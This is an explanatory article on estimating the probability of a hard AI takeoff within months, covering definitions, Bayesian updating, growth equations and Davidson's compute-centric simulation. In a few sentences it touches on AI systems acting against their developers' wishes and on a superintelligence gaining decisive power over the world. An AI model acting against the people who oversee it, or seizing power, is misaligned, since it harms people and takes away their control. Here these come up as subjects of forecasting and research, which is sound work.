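# Hard takeoff timelines: how the probability of a fast AI takeoff within months is estimated and revised

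## What a hard takeoff is and how a probability for it is put together

A hard takeoff, or fast takeoff, is a transition from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to vastly superhuman AI within months or less. A soft or slow takeoff takes years or decades, with many intermediate systems in use along the way. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at all intellectual activities could design even better machines, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion".

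No hard takeoff has happened, so nobody can estimate its probability by counting past cases. The published figures are degrees of belief, which people reach through growth equations, simulations, historical comparisons, surveys and plain judgement. The figures differ partly because people disagree about the evidence and partly because they describe different events.

### Where the clock starts and stops

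Timing a takeoff requires a starting point, an end point and a cut-off between fast and slow, and writers have chosen all three differently. In a page on the history of world output for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo calls the criteria for a takeoff "generally ambiguous". He cites Nick Bostrom's scale from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A four-month takeoff is moderate on that scale, although many later writers would call it hard. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) also reserves "hard" for takeoffs that last minutes, hours or days, and concedes that the boundary with a soft takeoff is imprecise.

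The end point is also ambiguous. One common definition of superintelligence requires only that an AI be somewhat better than the best human in every field. Under a much stronger definition, the AI must be able to outthink the whole of human civilization, and such a system might arrive a good deal later.

More recent forecasters tend to measure takeoff from milestones below human level, which they can define more precisely. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measures from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value, to when it could do all of them as well as a human professional. He calls that second point AGI (artificial general intelligence).

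*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, starts with a "superhuman coder". With such a system, an AI company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each doing the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. The forecast ends with a system that surpasses the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best professional and the median one.

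Researchers who survey AI experts usually ask about the two years after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do human work at least as well as humans. In 2018, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using world economic output instead of machine intelligence to define takeoff speed. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

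| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries |
| Sarma | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Hard: minutes, hours or days. Soft: many months or years |
| Expert surveys | HLMI | Machines far better than humans at most or all professions | Two years |
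| Davidson | AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could do 100% (AGI) | Several cut-offs, from three months to ten years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | No cut-off; a spread of possible dates |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling of world output | The first one-year doubling | Slow if the four-year doubling is complete first |

A hypothetical timeline shows how much this matters. Suppose AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks appears in January 2030, a superhuman coder in January 2031, AGI in June 2032 and superintelligence in October 2032. The step from AGI to superintelligence takes four months, which is a hard takeoff in the months-or-less sense, a moderate one for Bostrom and a "yes" to the survey question. Takeoff lasts 29 months by Davidson's measure, which runs from the 20% level to AGI, and 21 months by Kokotajlo and Lifland's, which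 runs from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. These dates don't settle Christiano's question, which depends on how the economy grew in the meantime.

Even a small shift in the starting point can change how fast a takeoff appears. Davidson's takeoffs are slower when he measures from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research instead of the tasks in the whole economy. He expects companies to automate AI research first, so by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive work, it is already doing more than 20% of the research and speeding up its own improvement.

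Forecasts that measure takeoff differently can still be partly compared. Whatever happens within months also happens within two years, so a person's answer to the two-year survey question is a ceiling on their probability of a takeoff within months, provided the end points match. If the superhuman coder comes before AGI, as its narrower definition suggests, the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence includes the time from AGI to superintelligence. A forecaster's probability that the longer period fits within a year is then a floor on their probability that the shorter one does. Davidson's main measure gives neither a floor nor a ceiling because it stops at AGI, where a hard takeoff begins. He estimates the step from AGI to superintelligence separately.

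### What is speeding up

The sources also differ about which quantity takes off. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that several recent models track the *efficiency* of AI, the amount of cognitive work that a given stock of computer chips yields. In these models, AI labour equals the number of chips multiplied by efficiency, so doubling efficiency gives a company twice as many AI workers of the same ability. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the best path presumably mixes the two. But a model in which efficiency rises a thousandfold within months does not establish that a thousand times as many human-level researchers amount to a superintelligence.

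*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The definition doesn't specify a level of capability, so an explosion could begin while AI is still below human level in many fields, and it could end before AI is vastly superhuman. An intelligence explosion in this sense is therefore different from a hard takeoff, but its probability is still evidence, probably strong evidence, about how likely a hard takeoff is.

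People outside the laboratory might not notice a hard takeoff, because takeoff speed is different from the speed at which the world changes. Sarma's note is mainly about this distinction. It defines takeoff speed as the rate of change of the AI systems' level of intelligence, and says people confuse this with the rate of change of the world around them because the word "explosion" brings a physical blast to mind. The distinction holds whether or not one accepts Sarma's further argument that a hard takeoff would be *less* disruptive than a soft one if the systems had the right values, since more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. That argument depends entirely on the condition about values, and Sarma also notes that a soft takeoff may leave people time to step in if the first systems turn out to have flaws.

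The two speeds will probably differ. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI may not accelerate technology very much, because scientific experiments take time, specialized materials need supply chains and regulators have to give approval. Davidson's definition separates the two speeds by using milestones for what AI *could* readily automate, whether or not firms have automated it. He weakly expects AI's economic effects to lag behind its capabilities if developers give it the goals they intend. If they fail, he expects the reverse, since AI systems acting against human wishes would not depend on firms to deploy them.

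Christiano defines takeoff by its effects. To see what this definition captures, suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output adds to it.

- If AI output doubles every year, total output never doubles within a year, and the takeoff is not fast.
- If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only 12.5. Over the four years before that, total output has risen by about an eighth, so the takeoff is fast.
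- Tripling is close to the boundary. The one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 100, by which time total output has gone from about 101 to 200 in four years. That is a hair short of doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference.

AI output follows a smooth curve in all of these cases, so a fast takeoff requires steep growth but not a sudden jump. The economic measure can also fail to detect a takeoff entirely. If a company kept its best systems to itself until they were superhuman, world output could stay on its old trend throughout the takeoff.

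### The date and the speed

People in the field use "timelines" for the question of when AGI will arrive and "takeoff" for the separate question of how fast AI will advance afterwards. One person may expect AGI in 2029 and a ten-year climb from there to superintelligence, while another may expect no AGI until 2090 and then superintelligence within a week. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for one such combination, an early arrival with a gradual takeoff.

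A probability for a hard takeoff this century needs both answers:

P(hard takeoff this century) = P(AGI this century) × P(hard takeoff, given AGI this century)

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another. It asks how likely a hard takeoff is if AGI does arrive, and ignores the futures in which it doesn't. No further term is necessary, because a hard takeoff by definition starts from about human level. (The formula ignores the sliver of cases in which AGI arrives at the very end of the century and the takeoff spills over into the next.)

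Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 10% chance of a hard takeoff if AGI arrives. Their probability of a hard takeoff this century is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. A second forecaster who agrees on the 80% but gives a 30% chance of a hard takeoff if AGI arrives gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%. If the first forecaster became certain of AGI this century, their estimate would rise only from 8% to 10%. So among people who already think AGI this century is likely, disagreement about a hard takeoff this century must come mostly from how likely they think one is if AGI arrives. Over a short horizon, such as the next three years, the date of AGI matters much more.

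The condition has to be the same in both terms, which is easy to get wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland condition their forecast on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. Takeoff speed could differ after a later arrival, and Davidson's model gives some reason to think it would, because a lower computing requirement for AGI in that model both brings the date forward and shortens the takeoff.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to AGI arriving before 2040 and a 30% chance to it arriving between 2040 and 2100. The forecaster puts the chance of a hard takeoff at 40% in the first case and 10% in the second. The total chance of a hard takeoff is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 23%. If AGI arrives this century, the chance is 0.23 ÷ 0.8, or about 29%. Multiplying the 80% chance of AGI this century by 40% would give 32%, which is too high because the 40% applies only to AGI before 2040.

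It is tempting to take the median date from one survey, the median takeoff probability from another, and multiply. This fails for two reasons. The groups will usually have answered about different things, since one survey's AGI is not another's HLMI, and an expert who thinks of AGI as a modest milestone will expect a longer road from there to superintelligence. The other reason is arithmetical, and it applies even when everyone answers the same questions. Take three imaginary forecasters:

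| Forecaster | AGI this century | Hard takeoff, given AGI | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Cleo | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Median | 80% | 30% | 9% |

The product of the two medians is 24%, but the median of the products is 9%, and none of the three people believes the probability is close to 24%. The correct method is to multiply each person's answers together before summarizing across people. This is impossible when the two questions go to separate groups, because no one has answered both.

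### How evidence should move the number

Suppose someone has settled on 10% for a hard takeoff given AGI, and then learns something new. Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if a hard takeoff is coming than if it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

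If an observation is twice as probable under the hard-takeoff hypothesis as under the alternative, it changes odds of 1 to 9 (a probability of 10%) to 2 to 9, which is 2 in 11, or 18%. A likelihood ratio of 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31%, and a ratio of one half gives 1 to 18, or about 5%. Going from 10% to 90% would require a ratio of 81.

An observation can be striking and still barely change the probability of a hard takeoff, if it is about as likely before a soft one. For example, the AI company Anthropic says that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite. One would expect something like this before either kind of takeoff. If the probability of seeing it were 90% before a hard takeoff and 60% before a soft one (both numbers are invented), the ratio would be 1.5, and the forecaster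 would raise the probability of a hard takeoff from 10% to about 14%. The same news might change a forecast of *when* AGI arrives much more.

By the same rule, a forecaster who would raise their estimate on seeing a result has to lower it on not seeing it. On those invented numbers, the probability of the share staying low was 10% with a hard takeoff ahead and 40% without one, a ratio of a quarter. A forecaster who saw the share stay low should therefore have lowered their estimate from 10% to under 3%.

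The ratios for separate pieces of evidence multiply, so two ratios of 2 make a ratio of 4, but only if the second observation is just as informative to someone who already knows the first. Two companies' reports that AI writes most of their code are close to a single observation. A forecaster can also report a much higher probability without having learned anything about AI, by switching from Bostrom's time limit for a hard takeoff to the survey's two years.

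None of this shows where the initial 10% should come from. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to their forecast acknowledging that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They think this is unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Such judgement is usually tested by its calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens.

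Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, and the first arrival of AGI will supply just one result. Suppose one forecaster gave a hard takeoff a probability of 10% and another gave it 30%. If the takeoff is hard, the second forecaster will have given the outcome three times the probability that the first did. If it isn't, the first will have given the outcome 90% and the second 70%, a ratio of about 1.3, which is hardly enough to tell which forecaster was better.

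## What growth equations say about a takeoff within months

Most theoretical work on takeoff speed is an attempt to put numbers on Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which included no estimate of how fast the explosion would be. Good did estimate when the first "ultraintelligent" machine would arrive. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, sometimes dated 1965), he thought it "more probable than not" that this would happen within the twentieth century, in a passage Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

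Good's argument that each machine could design a better one doesn't guarantee an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor manages a 5% improvement, the next machine 2.5%, and so on. The machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21% better than the first. If instead every machine improves on the last by 10% and each step takes a year, a tenfold gain takes about 24 years. Predicting a takeoff within months also requires assumptions about how much each improvement helps with the next and how long each one takes.

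### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom supplies the missing quantities with a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, notes for an online reading group on the book, lists the formula as true by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities behave.

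Bostrom expects effort to rise when AI reaches human level, because success attracts investment. He expects it to rise faster after "crossover", the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Ordinary technologies are far from crossover. In an example from the reading-group notes, Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. This saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast.

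He also expects recalcitrance to be low or falling. The last missing insight might come when everything else is in place, the AI could quickly read everything on the internet, and its owners could buy more hardware. One participant in the reading group objected that developers would probably have used up the cheap data and hardware on the way to human level. These gains are also one-off, so they could speed up a takeoff briefly but couldn't sustain it.

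Bostrom's example starts with a system whose capability has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant human effort. Steady doubling means that the gain per month grows in proportion to intelligence, I, so recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. Bostrom then lets the AI add effort of its own in proportion to I. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows about a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if the rate of improvement is proportional to (1 + I) × I and the clock starts when the AI contributes as much effort as the humans.

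### The growth equation

Later models often combine effort and recalcitrance in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is some measure of AI capability, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. The constant k sets the speed at the start, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly capability speeds up further improvement. Ord writes r for this exponent, but other authors use r for a different quantity. If effort is proportional to A, then p is 1 when recalcitrance stays constant, 2 when it falls as 1/A, and 0 when it doubles whenever A doubles.

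When p is below 1, A keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the one before. When p is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fixed proportion, which is about 13% when p = 1.2. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, so the curve approaches a vertical line at some date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

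Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 5 a year. At its initial rate, A would double about every seven weeks.

| Gain in A | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 7 months | 5.5 months | 4.4 months |
| Hundredfold | 18 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Thousandfold | 36 months | 17 months | 9 months |
| Millionfold | 15 years | 33 months | 11 months |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 12 months |

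The exponent matters much more for a millionfold gain than for a hundredfold one, but the starting speed k matters equally for both because every time in the table is inversely proportional to it. As a result, a singularity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeoff within months. If k is 0.5 instead of 5, a hundredfold gain at p = 1.2 takes six years, even though the curve still becomes vertical four years later. If k is 20, a hundredfold gain at p = 0.8 takes four and a half months, even though that curve never becomes vertical.

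For a hundredfold gain within a year, the initial doubling time has to be about 33 days or less if p is 0.8, 55 days if p is 1 and 84 days if p is 1.2. Raising p from 0.8, which never produces a singularity, to 1.2, which does, therefore lengthens the maximum initial doubling time by a factor of 2.5. Two forecasters could easily disagree about the initial doubling time by a larger factor.

Using the equation doesn't require believing in infinite intelligence. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite, and he thinks a model can succeed by fitting a limited part of the path. With p = 1.2 and k = 5, A passes 100 in the eighth month, so the hundredfold gain would already have happened if the equation stopped working a month later.

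### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort, since two teams may have the same idea and large projects are hard to coordinate. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 62% faster. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once technology has doubled, the same researchers improve it at only 71% of the earlier percentage rate.

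With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this equation is slower than exponential. It can keep up an exponential pace only if the number of researchers keeps growing. AI changes the result because better AI *is* more research labour. With A as efficiency and C as the number of chips, L = C × A. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ × (CA)^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β and k = δC^λ. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour from better AI more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next improvement. For example, p is 1.2 when λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, and 0.8 when the two values are swapped.

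Adding chips raises k but leaves p unchanged. If λ is 0.7, doubling the chips raises k by 62%, which shortens the hundredfold gain at p = 1.2 from seven months to about four and a half. Two companies with equally good algorithms but different numbers of chips could therefore have quite different takeoffs.

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research and that the stock of chips grows slowly compared with A. It also assumes that λ and β stay constant as A rises, which nobody has been able to check. Many modellers instead use the ratio λ/β, the returns to research, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.

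Even the effect of extra effort is hard to observe. The reading-group notes on Bostrom report "surprisingly little relationship" between government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, and several measures of the technology's progress. A participant replied that genome sequencing did speed up when the human genome project brought in money. Neither case is much evidence about AI, but the contrast suggests that λ could differ a lot between fields.

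### Growth in steps

If dA/dt is a power of A, anything faster than exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the chosen formula. If dA/dt = A × log A instead, the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite at every date. Growth could take this form if A counts AI researchers and each researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they benefit a little from one another's work. Ord concedes that this is a narrow range of cases, and that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily push growth out of it.

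The range becomes much wider when Ord allows for AI improving in steps. Someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. He calls the time for one round the generation time, by analogy with epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, and only a finite number of rounds fit into a year if each takes at least some minimum time. Capability therefore can't become infinite in that year, however steeply it rises.

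If each generation adds A² to capability A, starting from A = 1, capability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. The smooth version of the same rule becomes infinite after one generation, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. But if a generation takes three months, the stepwise version grows 1,806-fold in a year.

A singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time, so the generation time has to fall towards zero fast enough for the total to be finite. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is two years. If the second instead takes half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter and so on, the total is infinite. When the generation time falls fast enough, a singularity occurs even if each generation adds only the same amount of capability.

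Ray Solomonoff proposed a mechanism for accelerating growth in 1985. Suppose researchers are AIs that run on computers and work on making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast and the next doubling takes one year, then six months, and so on, reaching a singularity after four years.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and developing a better training process could take months. An AI can revise the software wrapped around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of the system, so the gains would probably run out soon. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened the generations, continue at a fast exponential rate once they couldn't get any shorter,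 and finally level off.

This makes a singularity less likely, but a hard takeoff is still possible. If the minimum generation time is one month, twelve generations fit into a year, and each has to improve capability by 47% for a hundredfold gain. If it is three months, each of the four generations has to improve capability 3.2-fold, and if it is six months, each of the two has to improve it tenfold. A takeoff within months depends on whether single generations can achieve gains of this size.

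Accelerating growth is also weaker evidence of a coming singularity than some readers of the economic models would think. Ord points out that growth rates can rise forever without producing one. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. The measure would never become infinite at a finite date, but it would pass a hundred times its starting value in the eleventh month.

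### Diminishing returns

Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion have far too little support. He disputes the claim that rapid growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this so implausible at the outset that it needs very strong evidence, and he argues that ideas for improving AI will become harder to find, as they have in other fields. For example, a billion dollars of drug research in the United States (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

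Chips are Thorstad's closest example to AI. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took about 18 times as much research effort as at the start. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing the research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves and not from who works on them.

The growth equation already includes this effect, as β. The best reply to Thorstad is that rising difficulty prevents acceleration only if it grows faster than research labour, and in his own example it grows far more slowly. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies transistor counts roughly three-millionfold. If chips had supplied the research labour in proportion to their transistors, labour would have grown by that factor while the effort needed per doubling grew 18-fold. That would make λ about five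 times β, which puts p above 1. A long record of falling research productivity is therefore compatible with explosive growth if the research produces more researchers. However, chips did not supply the labour, factories cost billions of dollars and take years to build, and AI software may have much steeper diminishing returns than hardware had.

The same figures help settle part of Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom. Thorstad is right that effort on chips wasn't constant, so Bostrom can't infer from steady doublings that recalcitrance fell as 1/I. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per *unit* of improvement. A late doubling took 18 times the effort of an early one but added vastly more transistors, so effort per transistor fell, though slightly less steeply than Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's conclusion that recalcitrance rose depends on his further claim that intelligence grows much more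 slowly than computing power.

He supports this claim with research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. He also notes that if intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which many people will find hard to believe.

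Ord shows how much this depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess, are logarithms of a more basic quantity, the odds of winning against a fixed opponent, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in the odds. Taking a logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, and change p, without changing anything about the machines. There may be no right scale for intelligence.

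One can avoid the problem by letting A measure efficiency, but then the equation predicts only a larger AI workforce, not a superintelligence.

Thorstad also warns against extending a curve too far. World population grew so fast for much of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 gave an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Ord agrees that AI would level off too, perhaps because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and possibly well below the highest intelligence that is physically possible. The important disagreement is over whether AI would level off above or below superintelligence, which none of the equations determines.

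Thorstad's objections apply much more strongly to a superintelligence that can outthink all of civilization than to one that is only somewhat better than the best human in every field. He allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, so a few good generations of AI after AGI might be enough to reach the weaker kind.

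### Bottlenecks and slow experiments

One part that is hard to speed up can also hold back a whole process. Thorstad takes the arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of the work in a process but can't speed up the rest, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Speeding up the nine-tenths by a factor of 9 makes the whole 5 times as fast, and speeding them up by a factor of 100 makes it only 9.2 times as fast. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly objected to Bostrom that even with faster thinking, slower processes would soon limit progress.

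This is a good argument against a singularity, but a weaker one against a takeoff within months. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, even with no change in the shape of the curve. Whether that amounts to a hard takeoff depends on how long human researchers would have needed to get from AGI to superintelligence. A tenfold speed-up would cut five years of their work to six months, but fifty years of it would still take five years. Thorstad writes that even a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but his arithmetic shows that a bottleneck limits the speed of progress, not that it stops progress.

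Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, develops the bottleneck argument for physical experiments. He models an agent that learns by choosing hypotheses and testing them. With probability q the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. A more intelligent agent has a higher q, but a test takes the same time whoever chose it. If a fraction f of the hypotheses are productive, the chance that the next test is productive is

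q + (1 − q) × f

If half of the hypotheses are productive, a superintelligent agent with q = 0.9 chooses a productive one 95% of the time and an ordinary agent with q = 0.1 does so 55% of the time, so superintelligence makes discovery only 1.7 times as fast. If one in ten is productive, the figures are 91% and 19%, and discovery is 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this ratio approaches 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and it can't go higher however difficult the problem is.

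Luuk simulated six scenarios, running each a hundred times for every level of intelligence. The superintelligent agent finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one. The speed of testing mattered much more. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical science, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in purely digital work.

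He concludes that believers in a fast takeoff face a dilemma. Intelligence can speed up progress only a little when most hypotheses are productive, and when most are useless, its advantage is large mainly because the ordinary agent is so slow. In one comparison, filling three-quarters of the pool with useless hypotheses raised the superintelligent agent's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5, even though that agent took 13 steps instead of 12. If the tests are physical experiments, progress is slow even for an agent that wastes none of them.

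The best reply to Luuk's argument is that digital experiments can be fast and many can run at once, which he accepts. Improving AI algorithms is largely digital work. His argument also assumes that a superintelligence already exists and concerns how quickly it could acquire decisive power over the world, so it applies more to what follows a hard takeoff than to the takeoff itself. It would affect the takeoff if reaching superintelligence required new kinds of chips, or if the important experiments were training runs that last for months, in which case the test time would play much the same role as Ord's generation time.

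The ninefold limit deserves less weight than the point about test time. It depends on setting q to 0.1 for the ordinary agent. Luuk also simulates an agent with q = 0.009, and the limit relative to that agent is 100-fold. Nobody has measured where human scientists fall on this scale. The limit also covers only the gain from choosing which hypothesis to test, not the gain from running more tests at once. Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration of his argument, not an empirical model of deployed AI systems.

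### From the equations to a probability

A forecaster can use the equations to turn beliefs about the parts of a takeoff into a probability that it happens within a year. Suppose the forecaster thinks that getting from AGI to superintelligence requires a hundredfold gain in A, and considers starting speeds of k = 2, 4 and 8 a year equally likely. Suppose also that exponents of p = 0.8, 1 and 1.2 seem equally likely, whatever the starting speed. Four of the nine combinations produce the gain within a year: all three exponents at k = 8, and p = 1.2 at k = 4. The probability is therefore 4/9, or 44%. If the forecaster also sees an even chance that a ceiling or bottleneck would stop growth before A rises a hundredfold, the probability falls to 22%.

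If the three starting speeds are halved, only one of the nine combinations still produces a takeoff within months. The probability falls from 44% to 11%, even though the forecaster's views about diminishing returns haven't changed. Someone who argues only about whether p is above 1 could easily overlook this.

For the same reason, a forecast of a takeoff within months can be more reliable than a forecast of a singularity. Ord warns that very small differences near the borderline can determine whether growth ends in a singularity, while measurements of AI progress are rough. But with k = 5, a hundredfold gain takes 11.3 months if p is 0.99 and 10.8 months if p is 1.01, even though only p = 1.01 leads to a singularity.

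The inputs to the growth equations have to come from outside them. The philosopher David Chalmers argued for strong feedback in general because he thought more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person in design ability led to the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of a field, when easy discoveries were still available, and that it can't show the feedback stays strong through many rounds of improvement.

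Ord also concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, nobody can confirm or rule out a coming singularity from data over a limited range, because slow growth in one stretch can give way to faster growth in another. He would still count a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He wants AI companies to report their generation times.

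The length of the transition also depends on how large a gain in A separates AGI from superintelligence, which k and p do not determine. With k = 5 and p = 1, the transition takes five and a half months if a tenfold gain is enough and nearly three years if a millionfold gain is needed.

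## Simulation models and the probabilities they give

The nine-combination calculation is a small version of Monte Carlo simulation, the method behind most detailed models of takeoff. A modeller chooses a range of possible values for each uncertain input and decides how likely each part of the range is. A computer then draws a value for each input, calculates how long the takeoff would last, and repeats this thousands of times. If 2,600 of 10,000 runs reach superintelligence within a year, the model gives a 26% probability of a takeoff that fast.

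More runs make this percentage more stable but not more accurate. With 10,000 runs, chance typically moves a result of 26% by less than half a percentage point, while a badly chosen input range can move it by tens of points. The modeller also has to decide which inputs rise and fall together. If strong feedback usually comes with a fast start, very short and very long takeoffs both become more common. The runs also exclude anything the equations leave out, such as a government halting the research.

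### Davidson's compute-centric model

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson treats takeoff as a distance that AI developers cross at a certain speed. He measures the distance in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train a system multiplied by the quality of the training algorithms. If a new algorithm can produce the same system with a tenth of the computation, effective compute grows tenfold.

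Davidson assumes in the model that enough computation would have produced AGI even with the algorithms of 2020. His median guess is that this would have taken 10^36 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), about 300 billion times as much as a large training run used at the time. The gap that matters for takeoff is between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI. He guesses that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the less capable AI, but finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

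Biology offers weak clues to the size of the gap. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and Davidson thinks chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do 20% of human cognitive tasks even if evolution had shaped them for it. Making an AI model three times as large takes about ten times as much training computation, so the gap could be as small as tenfold. It could also be larger, because AI is much better at some tasks than at others and could automate a fifth of cognitive work by methods that don't lead to the rest. Davidson cites the economy of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, as a precedent. People may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of that time without coming close to automating them all.

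Effective compute grows through better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending. Davidson estimates that human effort alone would raise it about 3.2-fold a year on average, so a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years to cross. He then adds complications one at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human effort only, simple version | 8 years |
| Human effort only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
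| AI automates part of research and of the economy | 5 years |
| Random draws for the inputs, which exclude gaps too large for the AGI requirement | 4 years (median) |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 years (median) |

Automation makes the largest difference. Davidson conservatively guesses that AI will speed up AI research by a factor of 1.3 by the time it can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, with about a 30% chance that the factor is above 1.8. This speedup is modest, but it grows as AI takes over more of the research.

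In the full simulation, takeoff takes 0.8 years or less in a tenth of the runs and 1.2 years or less in a fifth, so the probability of a takeoff under a year lies between 10% and 20%. Davidson adjusted the results by judgement, mainly because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress around AGI and some delays in training and deploying systems. Conditional on AGI by 2100, he settled on 25% for a takeoff under a year and about 10% for one under three months, an estimate he calls especially non-robust. His adjustment therefore accounts for 5 to 15 percentage points of the 25%.

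The compute requirement for AGI is the most subjective input, and Davidson reports how his probabilities would change if his median for it were 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36.

| Length of takeoff (20% to 100% of tasks) | Median requirement 10^36 FLOP | Median requirement 10^31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 70% |
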